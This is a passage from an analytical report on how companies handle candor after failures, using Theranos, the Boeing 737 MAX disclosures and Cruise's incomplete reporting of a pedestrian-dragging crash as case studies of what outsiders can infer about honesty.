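Several employees had known about the problems since at least 2014. Erika Cheung joined the laboratory straight from college and ran its quality checks, in which a machine measures a sample whose correct value is known. She testified that roughly one check in four failed. Other staff raised similar concerns with Holmes and Balwani, who dismissed them or blamed something other than the device. Cheung resigned in 2014. The following year, while the Journal was preparing its article, the company's lawyers threatened in a letter to sue her. She then wrote to CMS about the laboratory, shortly before the inspection.

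Tyler Shultz, a grandson of the director George Shultz, also worked at Theranos. In March 2014 he wrote to New York State's public-health laboratory under the alias Colin Ramirez and described how the company handled proficiency testing (PT). An official replied that it sounded like "a form of PT cheating," and the state passed a complaint on to CMS. Shultz also took his concerns to Holmes, received a scathing reply from Balwani, and quit. In 2015 the company's lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign a statement, but he refused. He told the Journal in 2016 that his parents had spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. George Shultz had not acted on his grandson's warning and had at first sided with Holmes.

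Theranos also pressured people outside the company. After the widow of Ian Gibbons, one of its senior scientists, spoke to Carreyrou, a lawyer threatened to sue her if she kept making "false statements" about Holmes. Company representatives visited doctors and patients who had talked to the Journal and asked them to sign prepared statements saying the newspaper had misrepresented them. Two signed and one refused.

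This treatment was strong evidence about Theranos, but few outsiders could have used it in advance, because threats keep people quiet. A person familiar with the matter told Carreyrou that about a dozen doctors and nurses had complained to the company by late 2014. Arizona's attorney general and health department said they had received no complaints, so an outsider who checked with them would have found a clean record. Outsiders can more easily check beforehand what employees' contracts allow them to tell a regulator, at AI developers as well as laboratories.

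### What the courts established

In March 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Theranos, Holmes and Balwani of raising more than $700 million through a years-long fraud. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) announced that Holmes would give up voting control of the company as part of a settlement. According to ChemDiv's *Theranos chief executive Elizabeth Holmes charged with massive fraud*, she neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the criminal trials are better evidence of what happened.

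A jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of fraud against particular investors. It acquitted her on the four patient-related counts it decided and could not agree on three other investor counts. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those about patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million.

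The appeals court upheld all of this in February 2025. It agreed with the defendants that some former employees had given expert opinions without the required vetting, but held that the error was harmless because so much other evidence supported the verdicts. The court refused to rehear either case. Holmes asked for a commutation in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

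The verdicts establish that both executives deceived investors. The juries differed on patients, with one acquitting Holmes of defrauding them and the other convicting Balwani. Holmes's acquittals do not show that Theranos was candid with patients, because fraud requires proof of intent beyond reasonable doubt, and a company can fail at candor just by leaving people with results it has reason to distrust.

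### Comparing a fraud with an accident

Theranos is an awkward comparison for most companies because no sudden accident forced it to decide whether to be honest. Its executives had been misleading investors for years before Carreyrou called, and they continued to do so afterwards. Refusing to let outsiders verify the device was already part of the deception, so it is not surprising that more deception followed. An honest company whose product unexpectedly hurts someone faces a new decision about whether to be candid, and the Theranos case provides almost no evidence about what it would do.

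The case is more useful for showing which signals a deceptive company can obtain. Theranos had the valuation, the directors, the retail partner and the magazine coverage, so none of these reliably screens out deception. One case can't supply a likelihood ratio for the board, but the ratio is probably near 1, because appointing these directors put Holmes at little risk. They could not remove her or easily see inside the laboratory. If they had been able to send blood samples to a competitor whenever they liked and publish the results, appointing the same people would have been stronger evidence of honesty, because a deceptive company would have risked exposure.

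Refusing verification deserves more weight than secrecy, though how much depends on what the company refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one medical startup in 100 is fraudulent, and that 90% of the fraudulent ones and 30% of the honest ones keep their technology secret. Secrecy then raises the chance of fraud from 1% to only about 3%. Now suppose that 90% of fraudulent startups refuse a simple comparison with another laboratory, but only 5% of honest ones do, since it would reveal no secrets. Refusing that comparison raises the chance of fraud from 1% to about 15%. That wouldn't justify a pharmacy chain in accusing the startup of fraud, but it would be a strong reason to insist on the comparison before letting the startup test its customers.

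## Boeing: the 737 MAX and the years after it

Unlike Theranos, Boeing faced sudden accidents. On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. During the 19 weeks between the crashes, Boeing had to decide how much to tell airlines, pilots and regulators about the software that had pushed the first plane's nose down.

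### The software and the pilots' training

The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, and they made its nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn. Airline pilots would not normally fly such a turn, but the plane had to handle it safely to win approval. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the plane's angle of attack, the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS automatically adjusted the tail to push the nose down. One faulty sensor could make MCAS push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it, as happened in both crashes.

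Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a newly fitted sensor was wrong by 21 degrees and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power, and they landed safely, but the next crew had no extra pilot to help them.

As first designed, MCAS could act only in the high-speed turn, and Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) so in 2015. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the plane's full speed range, including the speeds around takeoff and landing. It disclosed the change to the FAA staff who judged whether the plane was airworthy, but not to the separate FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing admitted this in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021, under which prosecutors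 postponed a criminal case against the company.

That group's decision was worth a lot of money. Pilots who already flew the older 737 could complete a computer course in a few hours, whereas simulator training would take them off the schedule and tie up a machine costing millions. Boeing put the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million. AirInsight reported that Boeing would also have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA had required it.

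In August 2016 the FAA group provisionally chose the computer course. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed in a simulator that MCAS was running at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." The colleague replied, "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case." Until then, both men may have been honestly mistaken. But over the next two months the chief pilot twice asked the group to delete MCAS from its report on the plane, saying it operated outside normal flight. Neither man corrected the group's mistake. The group agreed, and in July 2017 it required only the computer course. Pilots' manuals also left MCAS out.

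Boeing's account was therefore inconsistent within a single agency. The company could truthfully say it had told the FAA about the change, but the FAA staff who most needed to know, for pilots' sake, still had the old description.

### What an outsider could see in 2018

The favorable signs included the 737's half-century in production, the FAA's certification of the MAX in March 2017, and the agency's continuous oversight of Boeing. But the 737's long record was mainly evidence about Boeing's engineering rather than its candor. The certificate could not distinguish candid manufacturers from evasive ones, because every manufacturer needs one to sell an airliner to US airlines.

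Boeing also had a record of misconduct. The Department of Justice listed a 1989 conviction over an employee who illegally obtained military planning documents, a 2006 agreement over procurement fraud, and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality problems. This record probably deserved modest weight, since a company with well over 100,000 employees can build up a similar one in 30 years without being unusually evasive.

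The FAA's oversight was weaker than it looked, because the agency had delegated part of it to Boeing. According to *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, Babu and colleagues, 2024), a court filing by relatives of people killed in the crashes, the FAA had been able since 2005 to authorize manufacturers to carry out checks it would otherwise make itself. At Boeing, employees known as authorized representatives acted for the FAA.

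Delegation makes practical sense because a manufacturer's engineers usually know a new plane better than any inspector, but the representatives worked for the company they were checking. House investigators named "conflicted representation" as one of five main factors behind the disasters, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing," as reported in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Some evidence from US industrial plants suggests that inspections encourage companies to report their own violations, but those inspectors work for the government. An outsider judging how much a regulator's presence matters should ask who employs the inspectors and how easily the company can get them overruled.

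### A warning that did not work

A smaller defect shows how delegation could fail. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, and every plane was supposed to display an "AOA disagree" alert if the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In July 2015 a software supplier fixed another fault in a way that accidentally made the alert work only on planes with an optional extra display, which fewer than 20% had. Boeing tested and accepted the fix without noticing. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest chronology.

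Boeing discovered the problem with the alert in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. An internal review concluded that it did not affect safety, and Boeing postponed the repair until 2020. One of the authorized representatives agreed to the delay, and nobody told the FAA. In October an employee argued for a bulletin to let pilots "know what they may be missing." Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that still described a working alert. By the time of the crash, about 200 planes had an alert that did not work.

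The FAA later agreed that the fault did not make the plane unsafe, but its acting head wrote that Boeing had been required to provide a working alert because the alert was part of the approved design. Indonesian investigators concluded that the Lion Air crew understood less of what was happening because the alert was missing. The fault mattered because pilots who had read the manual could take the absence of an alert to mean that their sensors agreed.

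Telling airlines about the fault in 2017 would have caused Boeing little more than embarrassment. Its silence was therefore a bad sign, but one that outsiders could not see. The supplier also knew about the fault, so a record existed outside Boeing, but it did not help while the supplier kept it private.

### Between the two crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing briefed the FAA about the alert. On November 6, 2018, it sent pilots a bulletin listing the alert as a possible sign of bad sensor data "if the AOA indicator option is installed." A careful reader might have inferred from this that most planes lacked a working alert. Boeing didn't explain the problem to the public until May 2019, 21 months after discovering it and only after press reports, and it blamed the supplier.

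Boeing disclosed MCAS in a similar way, with technically useful facts for some audiences and reassurance for others:

| Date in 2018 | What Boeing told people | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| November 6 | Pilots: bad sensor data could push the nose down repeatedly, and two switches would stop it | That a system called MCAS was responsible |
| Mid-November | Airlines: a further message, which named MCAS | Its earlier failure to tell the FAA's training group about the change |
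| November 13 | Television viewers: Boeing had been "very transparent," and the procedure was in the training manual | That the manuals did not describe MCAS |
| November 27 | The American Airlines pilots' union: MCAS was "just a little bit of software" | That one of its own test pilots had failed to control the same fault in a simulator |
| November 27 | The public: the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" | That its own safety review had found an "airplane safety issue" and engineers were redesigning MCAS |

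In the 2012 simulator test, Boeing's test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault, while FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. House investigators found that Boeing had not shared this result with its customers or the FAA.

Boeing's November 27 statement is the clearest case of concealment after the first crash, because early drafts were more candid. Some mentioned that Boeing was working with the FAA on a software update. On November 20, with the share price down almost 12% since the crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, complained that Boeing was spending too much time "playing defense." The next day he suggested removing the discussion of the update, and his staff did so. The final version instead highlighted evidence of pilot error and poor maintenance by Lion Air. The SEC (2022) found that Boeing and Muilenburg had negligently misled investors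 with this statement and others in April 2019. Boeing paid a penalty of $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

Boeing deserves some credit for the bulletin of November 6, which reached pilots eight days after the crash and described the steps that had saved the earlier Lion Air flight. A Boeing official told the pilots' union that these steps were the same no matter what had caused the nose to drop. A union official replied that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane."

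Boeing was also more open with the FAA than with the public about the future, since the two were working together on changes to MCAS. It was much less open about the past. The second of the two pilots, by then promoted to chief technical pilot, told the FAA's training group that he had not known about the expansion of MCAS. Boeing then gave the group a presentation claiming that both sides had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. The presentation did not mention that the group had agreed based on outdated information.

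In January 2019, Boeing's lawyers found the pilots' messages while collecting documents for a Justice Department investigation. They told Muilenburg, who considered the messages "concerning" but did not try to learn more, according to SEC findings that Ryan and colleagues reproduced. Boeing reportedly gave the messages to the Justice Department that February. The FAA did not receive them until October, about nine months after the lawyers found them and seven months after the second crash. The agency's head, Stephen Dickson, demanded an explanation for the delay.

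Muilenburg had told investors in April that "there was no surprise or gap" in how the plane won approval. By then he knew about the messages, which suggested a large gap.

### The settlement of 2021

Prosecutors gave Boeing no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not promptly disclosed the deception of the FAA. They gave it partial credit for cooperation, which began only after the first six months of their investigation. The Department of Justice wrote that Boeing's response during those months "frustrated" the investigation. Boeing later identified important documents and witnesses on its own initiative and supplied all the relevant facts it knew.

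The settlement came to just over $2.5 billion. Boeing agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines, including compensation already paid, and $500 million to the families of the dead. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than 10% of the total. It equaled what Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training, so by itself it only offset that saving. The 20-month grounding of the MAX cost the company far more.

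### Two employees or the whole company

The prosecutors decided against an independent monitor, partly because they considered the misconduct neither widespread nor the work of senior management. They blamed the two technical pilots, and noted that other employees had told different FAA staff about the change to MCAS.

The families argued that the conspiracy began in May 2013, three and a half years earlier than the settlement stated, and that it eventually included Muilenburg. Part of their evidence is redacted in the public copy of their filing, but other investigators' findings support some of the rest. By 2013, Boeing employees were planning to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system to avoid closer scrutiny, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says*. Avoiding simulator training was a goal of the whole MAX program.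 In 2014, the chief pilot wrote that colleagues would blame him for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars" if the FAA required more than the computer course.

Senior managers approved the expansion of MCAS in March 2016. Hours later, the chief pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual. House investigators could not establish whether anyone had told him about the expansion. He was the only individual prosecutors charged, and a federal jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. In October 2022, the judge handling Boeing's case ruled that the company's conspiracy had directly harmed the crash victims' families.

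The two pilots' conduct may be enough to explain why the FAA's training group relied on a false description. It cannot explain Boeing's silence about the alert, which involved several engineers, pilots and operations specialists, or the press statement, which the chief executive edited and approved. Boeing maintained that its senior leaders learned of the alert problem only after the Lion Air crash. The evidence on Boeing's candor after the first crash favors the families' view that the problem reached the top of the company.

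### An imposed compliance program

Boeing promised to run a program to prevent and detect fraud, and to report on it to prosecutors at least every three months, instead of accepting a monitor. The agreement thus became a second test, of whether a company becomes more candid when it has to build such a program. Boeing had appointed its first global chief compliance officer in May 2020. It later wrote rules for formal communication with regulators and trained employees to be open with them.

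On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the "door plug" in place had been missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without replacing the bolts, and Boeing could find no record of the work. In March, Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, told senators that Boeing had still not given investigators the names of everyone on its door team. Boeing replied that it had provided some names early on, and it then supplied the full list.

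The missing record differed from the failure in 2016, when the two pilots knowingly kept an important fact from the FAA. Boeing's managers may not have known that the bolts were missing, but they had good reason to distrust the factory's records. The Justice Department concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement, and it published its reasons in an attachment to its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). The attachment does not mention the Alaska Airlines accident, but it covers the same weakness. During the three years, Boeing had received numerous reports of workers breaking its rules for recording the removal of parts, a problem the FAA had raised repeatedly since 2019. Boeing had also received hundreds of internal reports of workers improperly stamping jobs as complete.

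Prosecutors found that senior executives had prioritized moving planes through the factory over reducing out-of-sequence work, a known source of defects. They also found that the compliance department had taken no part in assessing that risk. Boeing agreed only that these were the prosecutors' views.

None of this is a finding that Boeing deceived the FAA again. The program had dealt with how employees spoke to regulators but had not done enough in the factory, where the information came from. Before Boeing delivered each plane, an employee relied on the factory's records to certify to the FAA that it was airworthy, so an honest employee could sign a false certificate if those records were wrong.

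One piece of evidence suggests that the program helped. In April 2024, Boeing told prosecutors that workers at its South Carolina plant had falsely stamped records for another model, the 787. The disclosure was damaging, and prosecutors later cited it in explaining the breach. However, the 2021 agreement required Boeing to report evidence of fraud, and prosecutors were deciding at the time whether the company had complied. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what Boeing would have done without that pressure.

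One company's experience cannot show how Boeing would have behaved without its compliance program. But an outsider can learn almost nothing from a promise to create such a program, because companies routinely make that promise when they settle such cases. An outsider would learn more by finding out whether the compliance staff can inspect the underlying records and whether anyone checks those records against the product.

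### How the case ended

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States. The Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) would have required the company to pay the maximum fine, serve three years of probation and accept the independent monitor that prosecutors had thought unnecessary in 2021. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He objected to a diversity requirement for choosing the monitor and to the small role the deal gave the court.

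In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge instead. Boeing again admitted the facts and agreed to pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families. It also promised to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, which brought the total to more than $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a running summary of the case, the families asked a federal appeals court to intervene, but it refused in March 2026. The court held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the substance of the dismissal. In May it declined to rehear the case, and its decision took effect in June, leaving Boeing with no conviction over the MAX.

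The 2025 agreement also replaced the monitor with a consultant whom Boeing hires. Under the rejected plea, the monitor would have filed a summary of each annual report in the public court record. The consultant and Boeing report to the prosecutors instead, and because the charge was dismissed, there is no open case in which to file a summary. Airlines and passengers will therefore not get a regular outside account of whether Boeing's factory records can be trusted.

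## Cruise: the pedestrian dragged in San Francisco in October 2023

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, made most of its important choices about disclosure in a single morning, while Boeing made its choices over years. At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise briefed five groups of officials the next day, but only one group clearly understood afterward that the car had dragged her.

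### What Cruise had published before the crash

Cruise had published a safety report in November 2022 and an "impact report" the following March, and it described its mission as making cars that were "better than human." In July 2023 it ran full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "Humans are terrible drivers." All of this concerned how well the cars drove, and it gave outsiders almost no evidence of how the company would handle bad news, since an evasive company could have published the same things just as easily.

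The performance claims also depended on Cruise's own counting. Cruise said its cars had covered more than five million miles before one of them injured a pedestrian. *ODI Resume* (2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's summary of an investigation it had just closed, reports five collisions with pedestrians in Cruise's data, three of which caused injuries. The summary does not date the collisions or separate driverless cars from those with a human safety driver, so its count may be consistent with Cruise's claim.

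Mandatory crash data were more useful. Since 2021, NHTSA had required companies like Cruise to report certain crashes within a day, update the report on the tenth day, and update it again whenever they learned anything material. The form included a description of events before, during and after the crash, which the company wrote itself, as AI developers do under newer incident-reporting laws. After the dragging, Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details about its software's role to four of them, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

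Those four reports are the closest Cruise's publications came to a warning. An outsider could in principle have compared them with police reports or bystanders' videos and noticed that Cruise had left out what the car did. But it is unclear whether Cruise omitted this deliberately, or how many competitors' reports had similar gaps, so even a careful outsider could not have concluded much.

State data had a larger gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used a form to collect descriptions of crashes, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars driving under a testing permit. The car that dragged the pedestrian was operating under a commercial permit, so Cruise did not file the form.

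In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses ride-hailing companies and driverless passenger services, let Cruise expand in San Francisco. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) recorded that Cruise had met the requirements, but these requirements did not test whether it would be candid after an accident. By then driverless cars had got in the way of the city's firefighters and other emergency crews more than 50 times.

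The most telling signs were private and became public only after the crash. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, cited unnamed people who said that GM executives had asked whether Cruise's processes were robust enough and that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had dismissed such concerns. They also said Vogt had told staff that Cruise had to stand up to regulators the way Elon Musk does. Outsiders could see Cruise arguing with the city that summer, but a company can argue with officials and still tell them the truth.

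### When Cruise knew

The fullest account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response to the incident. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

Cruise could have known about the dragging on the first night. A contractor at the scene saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. Someone told him to bring his phone to the office instead of posting the images in the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the victim's privacy. The car's 45-second video of the whole accident was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28 a.m.

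At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, sent the first clear message about the dragging. He told an online channel with 77 members that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths after first stopping. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was underneath, Wood said he believed so. More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at 6:00, where they discussed the dragging. The chief operating officer, Gil West, messaged Vogt and five other leaders about the car's movement. Vogt suggested simulating how a Cruise car would have driven in the Nissan's place, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the report. The senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45.

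More than 100 employees had therefore heard about the dragging before the first briefing, at about 10:05 a.m., but some of the people giving the briefings had not. The chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about it. Two of the four employees who met city agencies that afternoon first learned of it when they watched the video with the officials.

### What each audience received

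| Audience on October 3 | What Cruise gave them that day | How the dragging became clear |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, from the early hours | A clip ending at about the moment of impact, and a statement that the car stopped immediately | Forbes reported it on October 6; Cruise confirmed it publicly on October 24 |
| Mayor's office, about 10:05 a.m. | The full video, twice, over a faulty connection | An adviser reportedly noticed the car move again, but nobody discussed the dragging |
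| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | An attempt to play the full video, which failed before the dragging | Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | The full video over a faulty connection, according to most Cruise staff; footage ending at the first stop, according to the DMV | Another government agency told the DMV; Cruise uploaded the video on October 13 |
| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m. | A telephone summary without the dragging; Cruise says it also offered the video, which a CPUC analyst denies | Cruise sent the video on October 19, after a formal request |
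| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times, over a good connection | Officials saw the car move and asked about it, and Cruise confirmed it |

Cruise did not volunteer in words at any of these meetings that its car had dragged the pedestrian. It did very badly on consistency, one of the five measures of candor, because six audiences were left with several different versions of the accident.

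### Letting the video "speak for itself"

After an accident, Cruise usually showed regulators a video and then answered their questions. Staff preparing for the NHTSA meeting chose the full video because they did not want anyone to accuse them of "hiding the ball." The video showed the car moving a second time, which Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the "biggest issue candidly." Wood prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved.

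NHTSA didn't ask, because it had not seen the car move again. Wood was playing the video from home over a bad internet connection, and the video kept freezing or going blank. At least two colleagues recalled that he once paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed. Staff later marked his prepared answer "not discussed." One of Cruise's lawyers wrote after the meeting that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA had the complete file.

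Other remarks in the meeting made the misunderstanding worse. A regulator asked whether the car's sensors could detect that a pedestrian was trapped, and Wood said yes. Engineers at Exponent, a consulting firm Cruise hired, later found that the software had briefly detected the woman's legs but had not identified or tracked her. Someone also said that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Witnesses disagree about who said this first, and it was probably about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had already moved with the woman underneath.

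The afternoon meeting with city officials shows that what viewers noticed depended heavily on the connection. Wood played the same video, and again nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, but this time the picture was clear. The officials asked to see it again, and one asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. One of the Cruise employees who had not known about the dragging compared seeing the car move again to a "jolt of lightning." Attentive viewers could therefore see the dragging in the video, which supports Cruise's claim that playing it was a real attempt at disclosure.

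But the method left viewers to find the most important fact, that the car had dragged the pedestrian, in one of nine small pictures on a shared screen. According to Cruise employees, some of the DMV officials looked away in shock. This resembles Milgrom's buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, except that Cruise did not have to choose which facts to leave out. Cruise could have solved the problem by saying in one sentence that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

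Some employees also realized that the method had failed. In a message that Luu transcribed, Fenrick wrote to a colleague after the DMV meeting that her "bigger concern" was that no regulator had "really clued in" to the car's second movement. Two other employees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard secondhand that someone at the meeting was relieved, and one of them recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet." Nobody called the DMV or NHTSA to explain the second movement.

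### The written reports

A bad connection cannot explain Cruise's written reports. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report to NHTSA. Fenrick, who did know, approved it. Colleagues made several changes, including replacing "launching" the pedestrian with "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report without mentioning the dragging, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video that showed it.

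Before filing the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly about the pedestrian's condition. One said there were none, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA there was nothing new. He had authority to decide this without a lawyer's review. The third report, filed on November 3 after GM urged Cruise to be more complete, was the first to mention that the car had pulled the woman forward. One of Cruise's lawyers still thought this disclosure was unnecessary because a forthcoming recall notice would cover it.

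Cruise's disclosure to the CPUC was similarly incomplete. The company's written answers on October 19 said that the car had pulled out of its lane before its final stop, but didn't mention that a person was underneath. The CPUC could learn that only by watching the attached video.

### Why Cruise left the press statement alone

Cruise had a legitimate complaint about the first news reports, which blamed its car and omitted the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had omitted it too. Vogt and the communications team spent the night trying to correct the reports. Their 12:53 a.m. statement did not mention the dragging, but the evidence suggests they did not yet know about it.

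By 6:45 a.m. they did know, and the senior leaders discussed revising the statement but decided against it. According to one person Quinn Emanuel interviewed, they thought Cruise would "lose credibility" by editing what it had already agreed to say. The communications chief, Aaron McLear, also wanted to avoid another round of news coverage, and later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press."

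Even if that was true, Cruise was already sharing information with the press. That afternoon, its staff kept showing reporters the short clip and falsely telling them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of this claim, which helped Cruise. A company lawyer stopped its use on October 13, but Cruise did not ask the outlets to correct it, even though it worked hard to correct a different false story that hurt the company.

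### How the omission came out

At 6:56 a.m. on October 3, a Cruise engineer warned that anyone could compare the clip of the impact with a bystander's video of the car's final position, see that the car had moved, and work out what had happened. The police might have kept the best evidence, but they had let Cruise take the car from the scene in exchange for a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging.

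On October 5 a Forbes reporter told Cruise that Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, had said the car dragged the victim. The reporter asked to see the video. Cruise decided not to respond to the question, and Forbes published Peskin's account the next day.

On October 10 the DMV asked for a longer video with all nine camera views. Three days later Cruise showed the agency a nine-minute version with only six views, which left out the lower front cameras that showed the impact and dragging most clearly. A DMV official objected that this was not the video the agency had seen before, and asked for the nine-camera version. Cruise uploaded the full video that day. On October 16 DMV and highway patrol officials accused Cruise of misleading them.

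It remains unclear which video Cruise showed the DMV on October 3. The official's remark may suggest that it was the full video. All but one of the Cruise attendees remembered the full video, and Wood said his computer's viewing history showed that file. But the meeting agenda linked to a 12-second clip Cruise had made with nine camera views, which ended before its car hit the pedestrian. Cruise's forensic check could not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel thought the full video more likely, but also thought it quite likely that the connection had prevented officials from seeing the dragging.

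The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the car's behavior and the company's failure to disclose it. Twenty-one minutes later, Vogt published a blog post that described the dragging but claimed that Cruise had "proactively shared" information, including the full video, with NHTSA, the DMV and the CPUC. About an hour before the post, the employee who dealt with the CPUC had told a colleague that Cruise had offered that agency the video but had not shared it until asked. There is no evidence that Vogt saw this message, but Cruise had the information it needed to avoid the misleading claim.

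Whether Cruise made the offer is disputed. The CPUC analyst who took the call swore that it did not. A second analyst, Dilgassa (2023), swore that she received no such offer either, but she dealt with Cruise only through the formal request. An internal comment from October 10, before the dispute began, supports Cruise's claim that it made the offer.

### Penalties and admissions

Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide within days of the suspension and recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt left, as did the chief product officer and the communications chief. Nine more people left in December, including leaders of the legal and government affairs teams, according to Cruise's statement accompanying the report. The company also cut about a quarter of its staff.

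Three authorities then imposed financial penalties:

| Authority | Amount | What Cruise accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | A settlement over 15 days of withheld information |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | A consent order with at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 | Responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record |

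In December 2023, the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000. The judge asked why it should not pay $7,500, the daily maximum, for each of the 15 days, and Cruise raised its offer to $112,500 (Claims Journal, 2024). In the federal consent order, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed its first two reports, but Cruise did not expressly admit this.

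Cruise made its strongest admission in the criminal case, which charged it with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Under a three-year agreement, prosecutors postponed the case while Cruise cooperated and set up a safety compliance program. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* credited the company with investigating itself thoroughly, publishing the results and parting with the employees responsible. Cruise's president promised a "firm commitment to transparency," according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. There was little time to test that promise, because Cruise had ceased operations by January 2025.

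Losing its California permits damaged Cruise far more than the three penalties did. The penalties add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that investors had valued at around $30 billion in 2021.

### How independent was the investigation?

Quinn Emanuel blamed the failure on poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument for this was that if Cruise had planned to hide the dragging from the DMV, it would hardly have sent the full video to NHTSA, and shown it to the police and fire departments, on the same day. Those agencies could talk to one another, and the DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency.

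One reason to be cautious about that finding is that Cruise paid the firm, whose clients were Cruise, its holding company and GM. Another is that the idea of an outside review arose partly as a way to prove the DMV wrong. On the day of the suspension, Bleich wrote that nobody would trust the word of Cruise employees and suggested hiring an outside firm. David Estrada, the head of government affairs, agreed and thought that proving the DMV wrong would be "important reputation saving."

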